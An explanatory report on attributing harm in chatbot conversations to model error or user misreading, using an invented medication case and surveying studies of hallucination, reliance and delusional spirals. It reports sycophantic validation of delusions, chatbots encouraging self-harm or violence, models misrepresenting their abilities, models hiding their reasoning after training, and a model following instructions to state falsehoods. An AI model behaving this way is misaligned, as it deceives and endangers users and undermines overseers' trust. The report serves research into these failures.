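# Attributing harm in human-AI conversations to model errors or to user interpretation

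## What it means to attribute harm from a conversation

To attribute harm from a conversation with an AI chatbot is to find out which events in and around the conversation caused the harm, and which people or organisations were responsible for those events. The chatbots discussed here use a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies in ordinary language. People ask chatbots about medicines, contracts, quarrels and their own state of mind, and some come to harm after acting on the replies. The model may have given a wrong answer, or the person may have misunderstood a right one or relied on it too heavily. Several of these often happen in one conversation, as in the following invented case.

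Marta buys allergy tablets from an online pharmacy, which runs a chatbot built on another company's model. She uploads a photo of the leaflet without reading it and asks how often she can take the tablets and whether they will make her sleepy. She doesn't mention that she drives. The chatbot answers that she can take one tablet every eight hours, that the drug has been on sale since the 1990s, that most people don't feel drowsy on it, and that she should wait two hours after a tablet before driving. The interval on the leaflet is twelve hours, and the drug came out in 2004. Marta concludes that the tablets don't cause drowsiness. She takes one at seven in the morning and another at three in the afternoon. Just then her brother calls to ask for a lift from the station, and she sets off at once. She falls asleep at the wheel, hits a wall and breaks her wrist.

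### Six stages and the words for what goes wrong

Six stages lead from Marta's question to the accident:

1. What the user tells the model: Marta supplies the leaflet and leaves out the driving.
2. How the model interprets the request: the chatbot treats hers as a general question about the tablets.
3. What the model answers: two errors, a true reassurance and a true warning.
4. What the user understands: the reassurance, without the warning.
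5. What the user believes: eight hours is safe, and she will stay awake.
6. What the user does: she takes the second tablet early and drives.

Marta's saved chat contains her question and the chatbot's answer in full, but it ends hours before she picks up the car keys. An investigator has to infer most of the rest. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise answers in real conversations, notes that transcripts in general record what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

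Researchers have names for most of the things that can go wrong along the way.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality error | A statement that is false about the world | "On sale since the 1990s", for a drug that came out in 2004 |
| Faithfulness error | A statement that departs from the source the model received, whether or not it is true | Eight hours, where the leaflet has twelve |
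| Misreading | The user takes from the output something that is not in it, or misses something that is | "Most people do not feel drowsy" becomes "these don't cause drowsiness" |
| Trust | The user's attitude towards the system | Marta thinks a pharmacy's chatbot must know its medicines |
| Reliance | The user's behaviour of following the system's answer | She takes the second tablet after eight hours |
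| Over-reliance | In most studies, accepting an answer that is wrong | She accepts the eight hours with the leaflet within reach |
| Sycophancy | A model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy | Had Marta written that tablets never affect her, a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed |

Researchers use "hallucination" for both factuality and faithfulness errors, meaning output that reads as fact but lacks support from the evidence it should rest on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same division. An answer can contain one kind of error without the other. If the leaflet had contained a misprint and the chatbot had given the correct interval anyway, its answer would have been unfaithful but true. Usage varies between studies. For *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test for language models, annotators marked an answer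 as unfaithful when the model had misinterpreted the question, so misinterpretation by the model counts as hallucination there.

Trust and reliance are easier to confuse, and the confusion matters more, because a questionnaire can measure trust while only behaviour shows reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust. The reverse dissociation turns up as well: *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions put to chatbots, cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how far people relied on AI without changing how far they trusted it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people also rely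 on a system to save time or effort. Marta may have skipped the leaflet because she had great faith in the chatbot, or because her brother was waiting. Her behaviour would look the same either way. (Formal definitions of reliance get round this by comparing the user's own answer with the system's.)

Sycophancy is a model error that also affects how much users trust the model. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers higher than people who talked to a non-sycophantic model did, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that an answer was sound.

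### Cause, prevention and liability

"Whose fault was it?" combines three questions: what caused the harm, who could reasonably have prevented it, and who is legally liable. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar division, taken from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, between being a cause of an event, having a duty that comes with one's role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military human-AI teams, gives a similar list in plainer words, phrasing the question about roles as "whose duty was it". In Marta's accident, each question has a different answer.

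*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of an event as something without which the event would not have happened, or would have happened only later, with other conditions held fixed. Lawyers call the core of this definition the but-for test. Suppose Marta would have stayed awake if she had been waiting until seven in the evening for her second tablet, and would have told her brother to take a taxi if she had taken in the warning. Suppose also that a glance at the leaflet would have corrected her on both points. Then the wrong interval, the misreading, the hasty departure and the phone call are all causes of the accident.

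Her brother couldn't have been expected to prevent the harm, since he had no way of knowing about the tablets. Porter and colleagues give two conditions for moral responsibility: the actor could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Marta plausibly meets both, because checking would have taken her ten seconds. The pharmacy meets them too, because it knew that customers would ask about doses and could have made the chatbot display the leaflet's dosing line word for word. The company that trained the model is a harder case, because it could have lowered the general rate of such errors but had never seen this leaflet. The chatbot is only a cause on Porter and colleagues' account, because an AI system can't choose to act differently and no legal system treats it as a person.

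Liability depends on further conditions. Porter and colleagues list four for negligence in common-law countries: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The pharmacy might be liable for Marta's wrist, or it might not, because its chatbot did warn her about driving. If she had hit a cyclist instead of a wall, the causes would be the same, but Marta herself might owe compensation. A party can even be liable without having done anything wrong, as when an employer is held responsible for an employee's negligence.

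Some investigators avoid talking about causes because people hear it as blame. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises staff investigating patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", but they think the worry is overstated. In their framework, causing a harm is necessary for liability but never enough for it. That seems right for conversations too. An investigator who won't call the misreading a cause, for fear of blaming Marta, also loses the chance to ask why the answer was so easy to misread.

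### Why "model error or user error" is the wrong choice

Choosing between model error and user error assumes that each harm has one cause. In Marta's case, removing either the wrong interval or the misreading would have prevented the accident, so the accident required both. Rothman and Greenland compare this to a light that needs a working bulb, sound wiring and a switch in the right position. People name the switch as the cause because flipping it is usually the last step. In a conversation that ends in harm, the user is nearly always the last to act, so it is tempting to blame user error whatever came before. Porter and colleagues describe how people in medicine and driving similarly tend to blame the nearest human. After a test vehicle run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

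The shares of harm attributed to different causes don't have to add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland show why with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 person-years, people who neither smoke nor drink have 1 case, drinkers who don't smoke have 3, smokers who don't drink have 4, and people who do both have 12. Without smoking, the last group's rate would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. Without alcohol, it would fall from 12 to 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two figures add up to 142% because some cases needed both smoking and alcohol and count towards both figures. Such sums have no upper limit. *The causal pie model*, which applies the idea to biology, describes a lamp that depends on five things as containing "500% causality".

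These percentages apply to groups, though. A single accident has no rate, so the claim that the chatbot was "60% responsible" for Marta's wrist injury isn't based on this kind of calculation. However, when a court divides a fixed sum of compensation between parties, the portions do have to add up to that sum.

Even the term "over-reliance" does not clearly separate model error from user error. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes it as a failure of the AI system, in which the system gives an incorrect response and the user fails to detect it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as something the user does. Both descriptions fit a case they mention, in which lawyers submitted a court brief without checking six citations that a language model had made up.

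A failure on one side can also contribute to a failure on the other. Ibrahim and colleagues note that sycophantic behaviour can lead users to take an output as definitive, especially when it matches what they already believe. Marta may have misread the answer partly because the comforting sentence, which was true, came before the warning. Reani and Tian (2026), in *LCAM*, a framework for diagnosing failures in conversations with AI, argue that a factually adequate response can still do harm if users cannot identify its limits or judge its relevance to them. A fact-check of the chatbot's answer would find two errors, one of which, the false date of the drug's release, harmed nobody. It would not flag the comforting sentence that misled her.

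### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has a scheme for classifying incidents. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) derived the scheme from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on press reports, and tried it on a random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
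|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | A developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse (intentional) | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | State-sponsored hackers use ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attacks on AI systems (intentional) | A cyberattack changes how the system behaves | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
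| AI failures (unintentional) | The system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased output | Faulty facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests |
| Failures of human oversight (unintentional) | People working with the system fail to catch its mistakes | Software flags 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still invalidate more than half of those |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | A working system does damage in its setting | Scheduling software leaves Starbucks staff with unpredictable hours |

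AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents. An incident can have several mechanisms, so the counts overlap, and to that extent the scheme already avoids forcing a choice between model error and user interpretation.

The wrong interval in the answer Marta received is clearly an AI failure. Her own part is harder to classify. Hoffmann describes failures of human oversight as concerning people who supervise a system or make the final decision with its advice, such as test reviewers, doctors and drivers. A customer with a question about tablets doesn't fit that description well. The category also mixes cause with preventability, since it includes crashes in which driver-assistance software returned control less than a second before impact, when the driver could hardly have done anything. Hoffmann acknowledges that people can misuse AI without malice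 and harm themselves, but sets those cases aside. No mechanism covers a user who misunderstands a sound answer. The study also excludes harms that don't occur as discrete incidents, and Hoffmann gives the effects of AI companions on human relationships as an example. A false belief that grows over months of conversation may not be counted unless it leads to a reportable event.

How common each kind of harm looks therefore depends on how one sorts the cases. De Miguel Velázquez (2025) writes in *Beyond Templates* that risks from the interaction between people and AI account for most real-world AI harms, while safety evaluations concentrate on the model. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 incidents from the same database that Hoffmann used, and found that over-reliance made up a sustained share of them over a decade. Neither result contradicts the count of 89 AI failures,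 since an incident like the lawyers' brief is both an AI failure and a case of over-reliance.

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of the companion app Replika shared on Reddit. It sorts the AI's part in harmful exchanges into four roles (perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler), according to how far the AI initiated the harm and how involved it was. The paper treats harm as something a user and an AI can create together. But the roles describe only the AI's side, and users chose which excerpts to post, so the scheme can't be used to determine whether a user misunderstood an answer or what the user did afterwards.

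Attributing harm requires investigating the individual case in a definite order. An investigator first assembles the record, then checks the output for false, unfaithful or missing content, and then looks for miscommunication between the user and the model. The investigator next examines how the user relied on the answer and, in a long conversation, how any false belief grew. These findings make it possible to test whether a different answer would have changed the outcome, and to work out which of the parties could have acted to prevent the harm.

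## Assembling the record and coding what each side did

Marta's saved chat doesn't show her thoughts, her drive to the station, what the pharmacy had told the model to do, or what text the software extracted from her photo. An investigator needs all of this to explain the accident, and no single party has it.

### What to collect and who holds it

| Evidence | What it can settle | Who usually holds it |
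|---|---|---|
| Full transcript with times, including edited and regenerated messages | What the user had read before acting | The user, through an export, and the company |
| Model version | Which model answered, and whether an update had just changed it | The company; some exports include it |
| System prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) | Whether the deployer asked for the behaviour | The company only |
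| Memory (notes carried over from earlier chats) | Which facts about the user the model had | The company; the user can sometimes see part of it |
| Documents and search results the model received | Whether the answer departed from its source | The company; the user has any file they uploaded |
| Reasoning traces and tool logs | Whether the model misunderstood the request or a tool failed | The company only |
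| Interface and on-screen warnings | What the user could have noticed | The deployer; the user, if they took screenshots |
| Phone records, messages to friends, medical notes, witnesses | What the user believed and did | The user, their family and third parties |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep their share of this material and give it to investigators on request. Public incident databases rarely contain it, because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive.

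The model's name alone doesn't identify what the user was talking to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users far more than the old one. Someone who used "GPT-4o" throughout that month used two systems that behaved differently. The system prompt can matter just as much. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made it bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user who had only the transcript might have attributed this to a hallucination instead of the edited prompt.

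Tool logs can also change who or what is to blame. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that gives generic advice whenever it fails to reach the customer's order history. Perhaps the pharmacy's software couldn't read Marta's photo, and the model fell back on a common interval for allergy tablets. The software would then be partly at fault, because it should have asked her for a better picture. Reasoning traces, the text some models produce while working towards an answer, might also reveal this, though they aren't fully dependable. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that training a model against bad reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

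The company may have deleted much of its material by the time anyone asks for it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, points out that a six-month minimum for keeping logs can run out before anyone notices a slow attack. The same problem arises when beliefs form slowly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. The eleven logs with dates each cover between 346 and 1,006 days, so a company that deleted its records after six months would have lost the beginning of every one.

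Users should therefore export their chats early, in a format that records the model version and the time of each message. ChatGPT's own data export gave Moore and colleagues both. PDF and Word files gave them neither, so they couldn't identify the model for the eight participants who had sent those. ChatGPT's export also stores a conversation as a branching tree, because every edited message or regenerated answer starts a new branch. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation, which is reasonable for counting messages, but for a single case it is better to keep them all. If a user regenerated an answer four times until the chatbot agreed with them, the discarded branches are the best evidence of what that user was looking for. The export also contains system and tool messages that influenced the replies but never appeared on the user's screen.

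Even without the company's records, Marta's chat and her leaflet are enough to prove that the chatbot gave the wrong interval and that it did warn her about driving. Her phone can show when her brother's call took place. But nobody outside the pharmacy and its supplier can tell whether the fault lay in the model, the system prompt or the photo-reading software. The investigator can therefore attribute the error to the chatbot as a product, but has to leave open how the developer and the deployer should share responsibility for it.

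### Coding the user and the chatbot separately

Marta's conversation has two messages, but the 19 logs contain 391,562, too many to weigh one by one. Researchers therefore code them, labelling each message for particular kinds of content. Labelling only whole conversations as "delusional" would not show who did what. Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, each for either the user's messages or the chatbot's. Several come in pairs. For instance, one code marks messages in which the chatbot claims to be sentient, and another marks messages in which the user takes it to be sentient.

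The team, which included a psychiatrist, started with 53 candidate codes and refined them over three rounds of labelling by hand. An LLM judge, a language model that does the labelling, then read each message in the logs together with the three before it and scored how well it matched each code from 0 to 10. Most codes counted as present at a score of at least 7, but the codes about self-harm and violence required at least 9.

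| Content of the message | Chatbot messages | User messages |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical themes, such as an AI "awakening" | 41.7% | 19.3% |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 15.5% |
| Claims or assumes that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Expresses friendship | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 5.8% |

Some codes apply to only one side. Chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in 65.0% of their messages, ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%, and misrepresented their own abilities in 36.7%. Users mentioned feeling isolated in 1.6% of their messages. All these averages weight participants equally, so that the one person who contributed 31% of the messages doesn't dominate them.

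The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did, but this doesn't establish that they were twice as responsible. Chatbots tend to write longer messages than users, so each message has more chances to match a code, and a chatbot that endorses a delusion may be repeating what the user has just said. Frequencies can't show who led. Several members of the team studied that question in a separate paper by fitting a model of mutual influence to the same logs.

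Moore and colleagues also looked at how the chatbot responded to users in crisis. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and within the next three messages the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After the 82 messages with violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%.

The way the team found its participants limits what one can infer from these numbers. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and people who still believe what a chatbot told them have little reason to come forward. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the remaining logs were bound to contain delusions. Without a comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, the study can't show that 65% is an unusual rate of affirmation,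 let alone that affirmation caused the harm. It does offer a close description of severe cases, some of which journalists had independently corroborated.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

To test the judge, Moore and colleagues took 20 messages for each code, ten that the judge had flagged and ten at random, and had three people label each one. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

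κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The judge and the human majority agreed on 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%. The judge said yes to 299 messages and the human majority to 191. Two raters who said yes at random in those proportions would agree 48.9% of the time, so kappa is .566. Among the three humans, kappa was .613, using a version for more than two raters.

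So the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but neither figure is especially high. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) cites values of about .60 to .75 for established schemes for coding psychotherapy sessions, and its own reviewers averaged .67 on both user messages and model responses. The full test set also overstates how well the judge would do on a real log. On the randomly drawn half, which is closer to a real log, its kappa was only .448.

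The raw counts for that half are more useful for deciding about a single message. The judge flagged 49 of the 280 random messages, and the humans confirmed 19 of those flags, so its precision (the share of flags that are right) was 39%. Its decisions not to flag a message were more reliable, since the humans agreed with 225 of 231. Even so, the judge missed 6 of the 25 messages in which the humans found the content.

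Precision varied widely between codes. Humans confirmed 13 of 14 flags for chatbots claiming sentience but only 4 of 13 for grand significance, so the 37.5% above could be a large overestimate. They confirmed 3 of 10 flags for chatbots facilitating violence, which is a reason for caution about the finding that chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases, because the researchers checked by hand every flagged user message behind that finding but not every chatbot reply.

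A low kappa can mean that the judge is poor or that the code is vague, and agreement among humans helps to show which. On facilitating violence, the humans agreed closely with each other (.880) but the judge agreed with them much less (.300), so the problem was the judge. On grand significance, the humans hardly agreed among themselves (.167), so a better model wouldn't help much without a clearer definition. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, had the second problem. On its code for what happened to the disputed claim, the judge agreed with humans (.52) about as little as two humans agreed with each other (.54).

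Kappa can also be low despite good agreement when a code is very rare. Moore and colleagues' raters agreed unanimously on 16 of 20 messages when judging whether the chatbot had dismissed counterevidence, but kappa was −.071. Nearly every answer was no, so chance alone would produce very high agreement. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations with AI, reports the same problem. Its LLM judge agreed with the researcher on sycophancy in 94.7% of cases, but kappa was only .64. Anyone who relies on such a judge should ask for the counts as well as the kappa.

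Statistics about large groups of messages can tolerate some of this noise. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) notes that errors in single labels partly cancel out when summed over a session. But they cancel only if they are unrelated to the comparison being made. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that errors which correlate with other variables bias the results, however small they are on average. For example, if a judge mistakes emotional language for sycophancy, chatbots will seem more sycophantic towards distressed users even when they aren't.

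Averaging over many messages doesn't make a finding about one message more reliable. When one user in the logs complained of no longer knowing what to believe from the chatbot, the judge labelled the message an expression of friendship. It labelled another message, in which a chatbot begged a user to put down a knife, as discouraging violence against others, though the danger seems to have been self-harm. Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human labelling. For the gravest user codes, two of them read every flagged message and kept 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. An investigator can likewise have two people read each important message in context, without knowing what the judge decided. The written finding should report any disagreement between them.

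### Potential and actualized harm

Moore and colleagues began with people who had come to harm, whereas Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, began with a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. They looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment: a user comes to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), makes value judgements that aren't really their own (value judgement distortion), or acts against their own values (action distortion).

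A transcript seldom shows whether the conversation harmed the user. Sharma and colleagues therefore distinguish disempowerment potential, where a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, from actualized disempowerment, where the conversation contains signs that it did. For example, a user might write that they sent the message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, or describe something they did because of a false belief.

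One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the remaining 110,233 for distortion potential, from none to severe. Severe reality distortion potential, which includes confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic reports severe rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion potential and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion potential. Actualized distortion of reality appeared in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. The researchers found no actualized distortion of value judgements.

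Roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential showed signs that the user had adopted the false belief. Moderate potential occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 would wrongly suggest that almost two thirds of the severe cases ended in harm, because the model checked for signs of actualized harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones. Actualized action distortion was slightly more common than severe action distortion potential, at 0.018% against 0.017%.

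Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", mostly concerning the user's state or attitude. At the severe level, about 1 in 300 conversations showed vulnerability (such as an acute crisis), 1 in 1,200 showed emotional attachment to the chatbot, 1 in 2,500 showed dependence on it for daily life, and 1 in 3,900 showed the user treating it as an authority over them. Both potential and actualized disempowerment generally became more common as these factors became more severe. The factors aren't harms or faults in themselves; people defer to their doctors, for example, for good reasons. They matter for attribution mainly because they are often visible in the chat, which affects what the company could have noticed.

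Claude most often distorted reality by sycophantically validating something the user already believed, and it rarely fabricated anything outright. Fact-checking the chatbot's own claims would miss most of what went wrong in these cases of validation. Anthropic stresses that users were "not being passively manipulated" and actively sought these answers. The company has an obvious interest in describing users this way, but it also concedes that Claude obliged them when it could have redirected them.

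The absence of any sign of harm in a log is very weak evidence that no harm occurred. The method can detect regret only if the user returns to the same conversation and expresses it. Marta never wrote to the pharmacy's chatbot again, so her conversation would count at most as potential, even though she broke her wrist. A distorted belief is even harder to detect, because the person who holds it thinks it is true. Most users with actualized reality distortion kept their distorted beliefs, and they gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

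For these reasons Sharma and colleagues regard their actualized rates as a probable lower bound. The screening model adds to the undercount, since it wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe ratings in a test. But the pipeline could also overcount, and wrongly flagging 1 conversation in 2,000 would produce the whole 0.048%. The researchers checked their severity ratings against one person's labels on 50 conversations, where the model matched the exact level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. They checked the ratings of actualized harm on only a handful of examples. They argue that an error-prone classifier would have turned up many false cases while they searched for those examples. This is reassuring, but it doesn't replace a proper test. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

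### Measuring risky behaviour instead of harm

Because transcripts reveal so little about harm, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, proposes that companies monitor only what the chatbot does. The researchers picked eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm and can be recognised in a single response. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, a human life history, a physical body or emotions. In the others, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps to violate another person's privacy.

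In their best detector, a classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious responses, and an LLM judge then makes the final decision on them. On test responses that a person had labelled, precision averaged .86 across the eight behaviours, and recall, the share of true instances that the detector finds, averaged .76. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was .79. Claims of emotion were the hardest to detect, and none of the systems they tried scored above .58 on them.

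These results come from artificial conversations that the researchers designed to provoke the behaviours. In real conversations, the detector's precision ranged from 97% on a small public set of delusion-linked responses to about 76% on excerpts from the companion app Replika, with wide margins of error. Role-play was a particular problem. The LLM judge on its own flagged 27% of the Replika responses for claiming a physical body, and most of those contained stage directions between asterisks. Whether a stage direction is a false claim depends on whether the user takes it for fiction, which a detector can't determine from the chatbot's words alone.

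Still, the two-step detector flagged 14.9% of responses in logs from the same group of people that Moore and colleagues studied, compared with 1.5% in a broad sample of ordinary chats. In those logs, a behaviour that had just occurred was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to recur in the next response. A company that sees a chatbot repeatedly claim to be lonely over many turns has a reason to look more closely, even though a single claim may mean nothing.

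The approach leaves out the user's half of the conversation and the outcome, so it can't detect a misreading or over-reliance, or distinguish a user who laughed at the chatbot's declaration of love from one who took it seriously. Because Akpinar and colleagues checked only flagged responses in the real conversations, they don't know how many instances the detector missed there or how common the behaviours are. They warn against using the flags to judge particular users or conversations. An investigator can still use a flag to find a message, but then has to read it and establish separately how it affected the user.

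The list of eight also leaves out much of what the chatbot can do wrong, including endorsing a delusion, which Moore and colleagues found in 29.4% of chatbot messages, and getting a fact wrong. The answer that told Marta to take her tablets every eight hours would not have been flagged.

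## Checking whether the model's output was false, unfaithful or incomplete

Harmful answers are often partly true. The chatbot that told Marta to take a tablet every eight hours also gave her correct advice about driving, so calling the whole answer right or wrong would explain little about her accident. An investigator instead checks it claim by claim:

1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
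2. Choose the evidence for each claim. For a statement about the world, this is the best independent source that existed at the time of the conversation. For a statement that the model should have taken from a document or a search result, it is that document or result.
3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A claim that ought to pass both tests gets two labels.
4. Mark the claims on which the harmful act depended.

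| Claim in Marta's answer | Evidence about the world | The leaflet | Did the accident depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tablet every eight hours | Contradicted | Contradicted (twelve hours) | Yes, she took the second tablet early |
| On sale since the 1990s | Contradicted (2004) | Unverifiable, no date given | No |
| Most people don't feel drowsy | Supported | Supported | Yes, in the stronger form in which she understood it |
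| Wait two hours after a tablet before driving | Supported | Supported | She missed it |

Splitting the output into claims can change their meaning by removing context. "You can drive after a tablet" isn't a fair extract from the last claim, and the third is true only with the word "most". The date of the evidence matters too. If the manufacturer had changed the interval a month after the accident, the new leaflet would be the wrong one to check against. "Unverifiable" means only that the investigator found no evidence for or against the claim, so the finding should record where they looked.

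Researchers usually summarise such a check as precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. Precision is useful for comparing models but can't explain a particular injury, because it counts every claim equally. Suppose the chatbot had given Marta a longer answer with 20 claims, and the evidence supported 17 of them. Its precision would be 85%. She could have followed the answer safely if the three unsupported claims concerned the launch date, the manufacturer's name and the colour of the box, but not if one of them was the interval. The score also doesn't mean that she had an 85% chance of being safe. Someone who acts on three of the 20 claims, picked at random, has about a 40% chance of picking at least one unsupported claim. In practice the choice isn't random, because people act on doses and deadlines far more than on launch dates.

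### From FActScore to judges that read the sources

Claim-splitting became a standard method through FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023 to measure the factual precision of long answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later work uses a successor called SAFE. In SAFE, a language model extracts the claims, runs five Google searches for each one and decides whether the results support it. But the model is given only the snippets on the results page, so it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

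Fan and colleagues built a judge that opens the sources. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of searches, typically reading up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then judges whether the cited source exists and matches the citation, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In one of their examples, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and wrote that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation was correct, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed this error.

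To test the judge, two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took them around ten hours. They agreed on 92.5% of the verdicts about content. The judge's verdicts matched their consensus on 87.9%, and SAFE's on 81.8%. Because the judge differs from human readers on about one claim in eight, people still have to check the claims that matter. A company with millions of chats can't check them all this way, but ten hours of reading is reasonable when one answer may have injured someone.

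### One claim, several categories

Comparing a finding with published research is hard because researchers classify the same errors in different ways. In early work on automatic summaries, an intrinsic hallucination contradicted the source document, while an extrinsic one added something that the document neither confirmed nor ruled out. Other researchers divide errors into factuality and faithfulness errors. HalluLens, a benchmark that Bang and colleagues published in 2025, redefined "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". Under its definitions, a hallucination is intrinsic if the information supplied with the request doesn't support it, and extrinsic if the knowledge that the model should have gained in training doesn't support it. Whether the output is false about the world is a separate question. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues,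 2026) follows these revised definitions.

The claim that Marta's drug has been on sale since the 1990s changes category from one scheme to the next.

| Scheme | Category of the claim |
|---|---|
| Original intrinsic and extrinsic | Extrinsic, because the leaflet gives no date |
| Factuality and faithfulness | A factuality error, and also a faithfulness error if the chatbot was supposed to answer only from the leaflet |
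| HalluLens | Intrinsic if the chatbot was supposed to answer only from the leaflet; otherwise extrinsic, provided the training data had the right date |

If the training data had the wrong date and the chatbot was free to draw on it, the claim would be false, but HalluLens would not count it as a hallucination because the model reproduced what it had learned. Outsiders can rarely check what the training data contained. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, but Fan and colleagues object that models learn from many other sources, so a conflict with Wikipedia doesn't prove a conflict with the training data.

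Benchmarks for particular settings add their own labels. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether answers about Korean finance stay faithful to the documents the model received. It labels answers contradictory if they conflict with those documents or with earlier messages, and unverifiable if they add outside claims. Both kinds of answer are intrinsic hallucinations in the HalluLens sense, but only the contradictory ones would be intrinsic in the original sense. An investigator can avoid most of this confusion by recording separately whether a claim is true and whether the supplied source supports it, and by leaving the word "hallucination" out of the finding.

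A model can be much better at staying faithful to a source than at getting facts right. In a University of Hong Kong ranking of 2025 models, GPT-o3 scored 100 for avoiding faithfulness errors but only 49 for avoiding factuality errors. Grok 4 scored 80 and 71. A model that never strays from a leaflet may still be unreliable on questions the leaflet doesn't cover.

A false claim may also have a cause that none of these categories reveals. Fan and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination when a search tool gives the model the wrong document, or when the model makes a mistake in reasoning. If the pharmacy's software had fetched an outdated leaflet with an eight-hour interval, the model would have copied it faithfully and the fault would lie with the retrieval. The deployer may also have told the model to say something false. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on how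 it tested the model, Anthropic says the model is more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that tell it to assert things it knows to be false, when it judges the harm to be low.

### Missing warnings and false premises

Claim-checking can't detect omissions because it covers only what the answer contains. If the chatbot had left out the advice about waiting two hours, the rest of what it said about drowsiness would have been true and faithful to the leaflet, but Marta would have had no warning about driving.

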